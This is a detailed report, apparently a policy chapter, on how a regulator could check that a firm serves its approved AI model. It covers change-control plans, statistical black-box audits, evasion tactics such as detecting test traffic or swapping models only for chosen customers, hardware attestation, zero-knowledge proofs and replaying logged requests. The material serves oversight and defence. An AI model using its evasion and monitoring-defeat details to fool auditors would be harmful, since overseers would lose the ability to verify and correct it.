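Medical device makers have the same problem with software they keep retraining. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan goes through the usual review.

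Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats and wants to retrain it each year on new patients. Its plan would specify the kind of data, the test, and the minimum share of irregular heartbeats that the software must detect. Only a version that passes can go on sale. The FDA expects such plans to cover a limited number of specific changes and to keep the device within its intended use. The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, if the changes stay within limits the provider documented in its first assessment.

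iRhythm, a California company that makes heart monitors, changed a device without new clearance, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023). The agency sent the letter to the firm's chief executive on May 25, 2023, after inspecting the firm from July 25 to August 12, 2022. Part of the complaint concerned marketing. MedTech Dive reported that iRhythm had begun to promote its Zio AT monitor for "near real-time monitoring" of "high-risk patients". The FDA reasoned that such patients are more likely to have a life-threatening irregular heartbeat, so a delayed warning could kill them. In its view, the new claim required a new clearance even if the device itself was the same.

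The agency also objected to changes in the hardware and built-in software. It removed the details from the public letter, but at least one change apparently adjusted an algorithm in a way that could cause "missed or incorrect detection" of heart problems, according to MassDevice. Under American device rules, the manufacturer first judges whether a change needs new clearance. The FDA wrote its letter more than nine months after the inspection ended. If Northgate could judge its own changes in the same way, it could serve a changed model for most of a year before anyone told it to stop.

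Change plans would suit Northgate's filter better than they would suit N-1. The filter has one narrow job, and testers can measure how well it does it. N-1 has thousands of uses, and further training to improve its programming might also make it better at hacking. Testers can check for the side effects they think of, but no plan can set a minimum score for an ability that nobody expected.

### What the approval file should record

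None of the three standards would work for every part of the system, so a workable approval file would use a different one for each part. It would demand identical files where changes are rare and hard to judge, and measured performance where they are frequent and easy to test. For Northgate, the file might look like this:

| Part of the system | What the file records | What Northgate may change alone | What needs new approval |
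|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every approved copy, at each level of precision | Nothing | Any further training or new rounding |
| System prompt and sampling settings | The full text and the permitted ranges | Wording and settings within those ranges | Removing a safety instruction |
| Tools | A list of tools and what each can do | Repairs | New abilities, such as sending payments |
| Biological weapons filter | A hash, test results and a minimum catch rate | Retraining that stays above the minimum | A lower minimum, or exempting some customers |
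| Routing | Which requests go to which model, and what users are told | Sending more risky requests to an approved weaker model | Using any model that is not in the file |

Salvador's model deployment card would be a natural place for these entries. The minimum catch rate needs a test that Northgate cannot study in advance. The regulator might keep a secret set of 2,000 dangerous requests and require the filter to catch 98 percent of them. A patched filter could then go live the same day only if it caught at least 1,960. The regulator would have to replace the requests from time to time, because Northgate could gradually learn what they were.

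The routing entry would have to cover trials of new models. Schnurr notes that AI companies often send randomly chosen users to an updated version to compare it with the current one. From outside, such a trial looks the same as Northgate secretly sending one request in twenty to N-2. It is unclear how far the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers these trials. An approval file could settle the matter by requiring Northgate to register each trial's model, share of traffic and end date.

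Northgate and the regulator would negotiate the limits on permitted changes. Northgate would want wide limits to avoid returning to the regulator, and officials with a backlog might be glad to agree. But wide enough limits would permit N-2.

Finally, Northgate would have to log the exact time of every change and keep each retired version for as long as it keeps its traffic logs. If testers sampled the service on Monday and Northgate patched it on Tuesday, a comparison with Tuesday's version could make an honest firm look guilty. If the old version had been deleted, a dishonest firm could also blame any mismatch on a patch, and nobody could check the claim.

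## Can testers tell from a service's answers that the model has been swapped?

The regulator has a copy of N-1 from the approval process, and like any customer it can buy access to Northgate's API. It can therefore check the service without Northgate's help, by comparing the answers that customers get with those the approved model gives. This is a black-box test: it uses only the answers, with no access to the weights or code behind the live service. An audit might run as follows:

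1. The regulator opens a paid account under a name that Northgate will not recognize.
2. It sends a fixed set of prompts, say 200, and saves the answers.
3. It runs the same prompts through its own copy of N-1, the reference copy, with the same settings.
4. It calculates how much the two sets of answers differ, and how often a difference that large would arise by chance if N-1 had written both.

The tester chooses in advance what rate of false alarms to accept. At the usual rate of 5 percent, an honest service fails one audit in twenty. A test's power is its chance of catching a real swap, so a test with 80 percent power misses one swap in five.

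### Why one answer proves nothing

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software turns the model's score zᵢ for each possible next token *i* into a probability with this formula:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is one of the sampling settings. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a higher one it picks other tokens more often. N-1 will therefore rarely write the same long answer twice. N-1 could also have written almost any single answer that comes from N-2, so testers can tell them apart only by the pattern over many answers.

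An honest service's answers also differ from the reference copy's for reasons unrelated to swapping. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, so in theory the regulator could compare answers word for word. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sending 100 prompts to several commercial services offering two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The answers never exactly matched what the same models wrote on the researchers' own machines. Different chips and software packages round numbers differently, and the rounding can depend on which other customers' requests a chip is processing at the same time.

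Providers also choose their own temperatures, add system prompts and make mistakes. Faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A useful test has to tolerate honest variation and still detect a different model. For Northgate, the variations that count as honest are those within the precision levels, prompts and settings that the approval file permits.

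### Asking, grading and studying style

One of the shortcuts Cai and colleagues also tried was to ask a model 500 times what it was. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer, and a system prompt telling the model that it was Meta's Llama usually defeated the check. Models answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. This method would not help with Northgate, since N-1 and N-2 would both name the same company.

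Another shortcut was to train a classifier, a program that learns each model's writing style from samples. In earlier work, such classifiers had told unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80 percent. When Cai's team used them to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Exams were little better at detecting rounded copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8. An exam would probably expose a much weaker substitute, but a firm can recognize public exam questions and send them to the right model. It can also keep its temperature setting secret and blame a slightly low score on the temperature.

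### Comparing two piles of answers

Most later work builds on a method from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference copy, then checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do.

This requires a measure of similarity, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao's team mainly used a simple one: k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token. If P is the reference copy and Q the service, the distance between them is

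D = average k(two answers from P) + average k(two answers from Q) − 2 × average k(one answer from each)

Suppose two 50-token answers from the reference copy agree at 10 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 10, and one from the reference copy agrees with one from the service at 8. The distance is 10 + 10 − (2 × 8) = 4. If N-1 had written all the answers, all three averages would be about 10 and the distance about zero.

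To judge whether a distance of 4 is large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and computes the distance again. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the service fails the test.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median chance of detecting rounded copies and watermarking, which subtly biases a model's word choices so that others can identify its text, was 77.4 percent. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test nearly always caught the swap, except between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three-quarters. It was much worse at detecting rounding from 32 bits to 16, which providers commonly consider acceptable.

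In the summer of 2024, the team then audited 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than $1.

### Ranking each answer

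A dishonest provider could learn to spot a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and take the prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The tester instead runs each prompt 100 times on a reference copy of the model on their own machine.

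Each answer gets a score based on how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens its words fall. (The score is the average logarithm of those positions.) The tester then works out where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers:

r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service is running the approved model, its answer is just another draw from the same source, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *n* prompts, the tester sorts the values of r from smallest to largest and computes

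ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

For 100 prompts, the sorted values should lie near 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. A large ω² means they bunch together, because the service's answers are too typical or too unusual for the model it claims to run.

Zhu's team measured their test's power, the probability that it detects a swap, and averaged it over every share of swapped requests from zero to 100 percent. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, usually better than the kernel test. It was at least 0.86 against hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. No method reliably caught 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

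The two tests also disagreed about one live service offering a Mistral model. The kernel test flagged it every time, but the rank test seldom did. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the kernel test flagged the service only about a fifth of the time. A regulator relying on the first result would have mistaken this formatting error for a model swap.

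### Watching for a change

Some APIs return, along with each token, the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest 5 to 20 candidates. These numbers reveal far more than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a one-letter prompt, "x", and request a single token in reply. They record the logarithms of the probabilities, repeat the request several times, and later do it all again. Their statistic is

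S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* and m is the number of tokens seen. The same shuffling procedure shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly requests would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the kernel test. The team watched 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others never answered. The method works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, did so.

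The method in a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing in the answers. The team found such prompts on 78 percent of the 131 services they tried by sending many short prompts three times each.

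A few samples can still suggest a change when nothing has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all give the same token one time in four (2 × 0.5³). The team therefore used five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes on 53 services. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which on January 29 had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight one.

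These trackers show only that something has changed since the first measurement, so they would miss the swap if Northgate had served N-2 since monitoring began. They also can't distinguish a swap from a software update. They would work best as an alarm that the regulator checks against Northgate's log of changes. If the probabilities jumped on a day with no logged change, inspectors would know which day to investigate.

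### Swapping only some requests

A firm has little reason to swap the model for every answer. If N-1 writes most answers and N-2 only a few, the average difference shrinks and becomes much harder to detect.

If a swapped answer were always recognizable, the regulator would need only the 59 requests worked out earlier to catch a 5 percent swap with 95 percent confidence, and 299 for a 1 percent swap. But N-2's answers mostly look like N-1's. Suppose a swapped answer raises some score by only one standard deviation, the typical spread of that score among honest answers. If 5 percent of answers are swapped, the average score rises by just 0.05 standard deviations. Averaging *n* answers shrinks the random error to 1/√n standard deviations, and a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 90 percent chance of detecting the swap requires the rise to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 times that error. The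 regulator therefore needs (2.93/0.05)² requests, or about 3,400.

| Share of requests swapped | Requests needed if swapped answers are always recognizable | Requests needed if each one shifts a score by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 25% | 11 | 140 |
| 10% | 29 | 860 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 86,000 |

Halving the share roughly doubles the number in the middle column and quadruples the one on the right. The cost would still be modest for a government. But with 3,400 answers, the test would flag any shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and a new batch of chips could easily cause one that small, so the regulator would catch the swap but also accuse many honest firms.

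When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of a large Llama model, the kernel test's power, or its chance of detecting the copy, fell to about 5 percent when the copy wrote a fifth of the answers. That is no better than the test's false alarm rate.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for outliers instead of a shifted average. Honest differences in settings tend to move all the answers a little, while a substitute produces a few answers that the approved model would have been very unlikely to write. Their method gives every answer a surprise score under the claimed model:

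z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

At each position *t*, sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to the token in the answer, so an unlikely token has a high sₜ. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that sₜ would have if the claimed model had written that token itself. If the sₜ values of a 30-token answer are expected to total 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and they total 58, the answer's score is (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6.

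Next, the tester finds the temperature that centers the whole batch's scores on zero, which removes most of the effect of unknown settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. In theory, only about one in 740 answers from the genuine model would score that high, but real services use settings that the theory doesn't account for. The team therefore simulated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the limit on the one that produced the most answers above 3. The limit was five to eight of 200 answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers, and a service that exceeded it failed.

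*API-TAIL* reports a false alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent in tests on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, the chance of detecting a 10 percent swap was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 set-ups, with a median of 99 percent. For a 5 percent swap, the chance ranged from zero to 96 percent. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took a few minutes on one chip.

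Mei's team adjusted both the kernel and rank tests to tolerate the same range of settings, and neither test then caught any of the 10 percent swaps in the main short-answer experiments. This result deserves some caution because Mei's team developed a competing method, but it fits with what Cai's team found.

The hardest substitute to catch was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When an outside company served it and the answers were long, the test detected a swap of 10 percent of the answers 69 percent of the time. When the answers came from the developer's own platform, the detection rate was zero, and it rose to only 7 percent with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. The substitute was the same in both cases, so how a firm serves a model presumably affects how easy a swap is to detect. These results matter most for Northgate, because N-2 could be just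 as close to N-1 if Northgate made it by training N-1 a little further.

Another recent method, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), estimates the size of the swap. It first measures how much evidence each request provides, then calculates how many requests the audit needs. If a test recognized half of all swapped answers and never misjudged an honest one, the audit would need 119 requests instead of the 59 in the table.

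### Audits of resellers

OpenAI, Google and other developers do not sell access to their models in some regions, including China, and a market has grown up for "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to pass requests on to the official models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a field audit of these resellers, found 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers.

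They used a fingerprinting program that sends specially written questions and matches the answers to the closest entry in a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. Answers from two resellers' GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4 9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

The team tested the method on six services it built, three honest and three with a swapped model. The fingerprints wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time and missed swaps 5 percent of the time. The kernel test's corresponding rates were 4.7 and 18.7 percent. At a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one failure on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

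It is less clear which models the resellers were really using. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, though a reseller cutting costs would more likely substitute a smaller or older one. The supposed GLM-4 also scored within about eight percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics exam, and a model that small should have done far worse. The program may have named the closest model in its library when the true one was missing. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports but does not prove a conclusion about the model's identity.

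A service can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but scored only about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent through Google. The team suspects that the resellers had turned off or cut back the reasoning the model does before it answers. The regulator should therefore test performance as well as identity.

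The regulator must buy access to N-1 directly from Northgate. If it bought access through a reseller and got a different model, it could blame the wrong company.

### Ways to avoid detection

One way a firm can try to cheat is to recognize test traffic and answer it with the approved model. Tests may be easy to spot because famous exam questions, repeated prompts and one-letter requests are unusual, and the fingerprinting questions are public. Chauvin's 2025 paper points out that treating testers differently could create inconsistencies and would be very embarrassing if discovered. That may deter a firm with a reputation to protect, but probably not an anonymous reseller.

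A firm can also make a swap harder to detect by returning less information with its answers. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025, four returned no probabilities, among them Anthropic. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked the cheapest form of tracking there, which uses one-token requests, though such requests still worked on OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues do not suggest that OpenAI did this to avoid monitoring, but ordinary business decisions can also make a service harder to check.

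Swapping the model only for certain customers is the hardest option to counter. Requests from an unaffected account won't reveal the swap, however many are sent. If Northgate chose 2 percent of its accounts at random and always gave them N-2, the regulator would need 149 separate accounts for a 95 percent chance of holding at least one affected account. If Northgate chose only large corporate clients with signed contracts, anonymous accounts would never receive N-2.

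### What a regulator has that a customer lacks

The regulator's main advantage over outsiders is its reference copy. Without one, outsiders can usually do little more with a closed model such as N-1 than watch for changes. The regulator could also run its copy on the same kind of chips and software that Northgate uses, to reduce the differences in answers caused by rounding.

The regulator also knows which settings it has approved. *API-TAIL* had to tolerate every temperature, penalty and default prompt that an honest provider might reasonably use, so it needed more outliers to flag a service. If N-1's file allows only a narrow range of settings, the regulator can require fewer outliers and catch smaller swaps. One service in that study added its own system prompt and failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. These failures are arguably false alarms for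 a customer who only wants the right weights, but adding the prompt could breach Northgate's approval.

A regulator could also make token probabilities a condition of approval, even if only official accounts could see them, and require Northgate to supply the sampling seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns, like Gao's and Zhu's, from checks that use a shared seed. With the seed, the reference copy should make nearly the same choices as the service if the model has not been swapped, so the regulator could check a single answer token by token.

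If the regulator also holds N-2, it can use a stronger test. For each answer, it can calculate the probability of the text under N-2 and under N-1, and take the logarithm of the ratio. No other test for deciding which of two known models wrote an answer has more power at the same false alarm rate. The evidence adds up over the tokens, so long answers are more revealing than short ones. But the test works only for the substitute the regulator has in mind, and Northgate might be using something else.

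Finally, the regulator could ask Northgate's customers for conversations they have already had. The rank test and the surprise score both work on ordinary prompts sent only once, so neither needs special test traffic. Northgate cannot reroute a request it has already answered. A customer that suspects it is getting a different model could also volunteer its records. The customer would have to hand over the whole conversation, including any instructions it gave the model, and could have edited the text. Northgate's traffic logs, which it must keep for 12 months, would help show whether the conversation is genuine.

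## Can a firm prove which model it is running?

Black-box tests would miss a swap that Northgate made only for customers it trusted. A regulator could instead require Northgate to supply evidence that N-1 wrote the answers. Gambling regulators already demand similar evidence, because a casino could cheat thousands of players by changing a slot machine's software.

### Slot machines and the filed hash

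When a test laboratory certifies a slot machine, it calculates a hash of the game's software, called a signature in the industry. An inspector can later hash the software in a machine on the casino floor, and if the two hashes match, the machine contains the certified version (GLI, *Gaming Authentication Terminal*, 2023). GLI, which tests gambling equipment, concedes that checking many machines this way is slow. The Washington State Gambling Commission offers a program called EagleCheck that compares the files on a computer with the ones the state approved (*EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*). In Ontario, AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* requires some gaming systems to pass a check before they start, at regular intervals while they run, and whenever the provincial regulator asks.

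Northgate could file a hash of N-1 in the same way. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody can work backwards from those characters to the weights. If N-1 has a trillion weights and takes up 2 terabytes, a computer reading 2 gigabytes per second would need about 17 minutes to hash it. *Hash Algorithms*, from OLGR, the gambling regulator in Queensland, Australia, also accepts a version called HMAC-SHA-256, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. If inspectors chose a new key for each visit, Northgate couldn't reply with a saved hash and would have to process the whole file again.

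A correct reply shows that Northgate still has the approved file, but not which file is running. An inspector can examine the same slot machine that players use, but Northgate could keep N-1 on one server for inspectors and answer customers with N-2 on thousands of others. A startup check on every server wouldn't help if Northgate controlled the checking software, which could report the approved hash whichever model was loaded.

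The regulator therefore needs a way to link the filed hash to the computation that produced an answer. Researchers have worked on three: using chips that report what they have loaded, proving the computation mathematically, and rerunning the request to see whether the answer is the same.

### Chips that report what they have loaded

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that encrypts the data it works on and keeps out the computer's other software, including the operating system. The chip can also sign a report, called an attestation, with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how to check an attestation. The checker confirms that the signature is genuine, that the hash of the loaded software and settings matches an approved one, and that the report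 contains a random number the checker has just sent. Without the random number, Northgate could replay an old report.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used attestation to connect a safety test to the answers that customers get later:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that runs them.
2. A protected environment starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key, and publishes an attestation that ties the key to the image.
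3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment runs the tests and publishes the score in a public registry, along with hashes of the model and the tests.
5. When a customer uses the service, another environment fetches the registry entry and loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match, it stops.
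6. The customer sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the test score, and the customer checks it against the registry.

Before the test, a protected environment can optionally make a lower-precision copy of the model and publish a signed record of both hashes, so outsiders can tell that the copy came from the original.

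The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a Llama model whose 8 billion weights were rounded to 4 bits. It ran on ordinary processors because these enclaves did not support AI chips. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model at higher precision on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, matches the cost on the unprotected processors. At these prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

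The rounded model also scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9 percent for the version on the GPU. Schnabl's team blames the gap on the lower precision and a shorter limit on text length, so the protection itself probably did little to lower the score. They expect a version on protected GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as an unprotected one.

NVIDIA's H100 has such a protected mode, but each chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and N-1 at 16-bit precision would need at least 25 chips. In April 2026, Ansari reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that protected computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support this. Smaller services already exist. Bicakci describes one from Microsoft Azure that runs a language model in a protected environment and publishes a list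 of the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

### When the firm owns the chips

Chip makers designed these features largely to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company. Under an approval regime, the suspected firm has the chips in its own building and can tamper with them. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the H100's protections do not defend the GPU against physical attack.

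Ansari's hardware survey sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly try software tricks, such as altering a chip's built-in code, and existing protections can deal with those if the manufacturer applies them properly. Better-equipped groups could measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disturb its voltage at the right moment to make a check fail. A state could edit a chip's circuits, though not on thousands of chips, and might prefer to plant a flaw at the factory. Northgate is a commercial firm, but with $40 billion in annual revenue it could afford much of the equipment in the higher tiers.

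Ansari cites a series of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's older protected environment, as a reason for caution. With a single stolen signing key, Northgate could sign false reports for any number of answers. The regulator could limit the damage by accepting signatures only from registered chips and investigating any chip whose signatures covered more answers than it could have produced.

Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for most firms and leaves traces that inspectors can find if a state tampers with it. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. A hardware attack would also take specialists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes an academic's estimate that Europe has at least 200 serious hardware security researchers. Northgate could hire a few of them, but each would be a potential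 witness.

The regulator would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl's team suggests running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that each checker can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the model.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing the amount. They write the statement as C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation, x the public input, w the secret and y the public result. For Northgate, x would be the customer's request, w the weights of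 N-1 and y the answer.

Northgate would first publish a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then have to show that the committed weights produce the answer. Proof systems do this with random checks that take much less computation than redoing the whole calculation.

In a textbook example of such a check, Northgate claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives C. Repeating the work takes a trillion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 300 million multiplications. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number of about two billion, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Modern systems extend this idea to every step in a model and use lookup tables for steps that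 aren't simple addition or multiplication.

These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-weight model. Two newer systems handle larger models, as Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports:

| System | Model | Proving time | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
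|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable ran on a single GPU, and a proof for a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. But it took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. This leakage would be acceptable for an open-weight model, or if only a regulator that already had the weights received the proofs.

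FlashProve, from Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden. It handled a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion weights for any one token. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token window. A separate option checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that a service makes at higher temperatures, and if Northgate cut an answer short, the proof would still pass for the shorter answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's cost at 71 to 93 times that of an ordinary server reading the same tokens.

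If Northgate used 60,000 of its chips to serve customers, and proving an answer took 50 times as long as producing it, proving every answer would take 3 million more chips. Proving one in 1,000 would take only 3,000. The regulator would have to choose which answers to prove after Northgate had sent them. Otherwise, Northgate could use N-1 only for the answers it knew it would have to prove.

A regulator that already holds N-1 can check an answer by running the request again, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs are therefore worthwhile mainly when the firm refuses to give anyone its weights, or when customers want to check the answers themselves.

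### Proofs and the model customers really use

A proof system works with whole numbers, but AI services normally calculate with rounded decimals, called floating-point numbers. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the calculations of a whole-number copy of the model. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 ranked the same token most likely as the original did in 86.3 percent of positions. Copies of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a mathematics exam, so they seem nearly as capable. FlashProve's copy disagreed with its original in 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another.

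Northgate would therefore have to either get approval for the whole-number copy of N-1 and serve that to everyone, or prove statements about a model its customers weren't using. Song points out that an honest firm that did the latter would sometimes fail to produce a proof, because the two versions had written different answers.

Song's design avoids the copy. The service runs as usual and saves its intermediate results. Northgate publishes a commitment to them, then proves that a random sample of steps is correct, allowing for normal rounding errors. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks catch at least one bad step with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*.

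With σ at one half, ten checks would catch 99.9 percent of cheats. Song requires 315 because the random choice of which steps to check comes from a hash of Northgate's own records, and the firm could alter the records slightly and try again until the checks missed every bad step. The 315 checks are in three groups of 105. The chance that all 105 checks in a group miss is 0.5^105, so even with 2^64 attempts the firm would have only about a one in two trillion chance of success. If the regulator supplied the randomness, 153 checks would be enough, though to a looser standard of certainty.

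However, a firm could swap slightly less than half of the work and always pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 checks. In tests on five models, honest work stayed within the rounding limits in all 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. But an actual proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not finished the argument that this faster version keeps everything hidden.

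*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. Its method commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals one random path through the network, which the checker verifies in about 12 milliseconds. This leaves most of the computation unexamined and exposes the weights along that path to the checker.

### Running the request again

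The regulator could check Northgate's model by re-running some of its requests, which takes no advanced cryptography. Northgate would log each request with everything that affected the answer: the conversation so far, the system prompt, the settings and the sampling seed. Every hour it would send the regulator a single hash of all the new entries, so that it couldn't change them later without being detected. The regulator would then pick entries at random, get them from Northgate, and run them through its reference copy of the model on computers it controlled.

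Song notes that such checks need the weights, the full conversation and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. The regulator would have all of them, so it could tell for almost every entry whether N-1 wrote the answer. It would need to check only 299 random entries, far fewer than a realistic black-box test needs, to have a 95 percent chance of catching a swap that affected 1 percent of entries. If each entry took 30 seconds, one server could check all 299 in two and a half hours.

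The firm should not choose the seed alone, because it could then generate ten answers with N-1 and send the one it liked best, and any of them would pass. Sable derives the seed partly from a random number that the customer supplies, and a regulator could require Northgate to do the same.

The weak point of this method is the log. Northgate could answer a customer with N-2 but log an answer written by N-1, or leave the request out of the log. To help catch this, Northgate could be required to send a signed receipt with every answer, containing a hash of the log entry. Undercover inspectors and willing customers would check that their receipts matched the log. A receipt for an answer that N-1 could not have written would be strong evidence that Northgate had used another model, because Northgate would have signed it.

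Logs also contain people's private conversations. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. The log entries could instead be re-run in a trusted execution environment that reports to officials only whether each answer matched. This could also settle where to do the checking, since the regulator might not trust Northgate's computers and Northgate might not want to send a copy of its valuable model weights to a government building.

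### Small differences between chips

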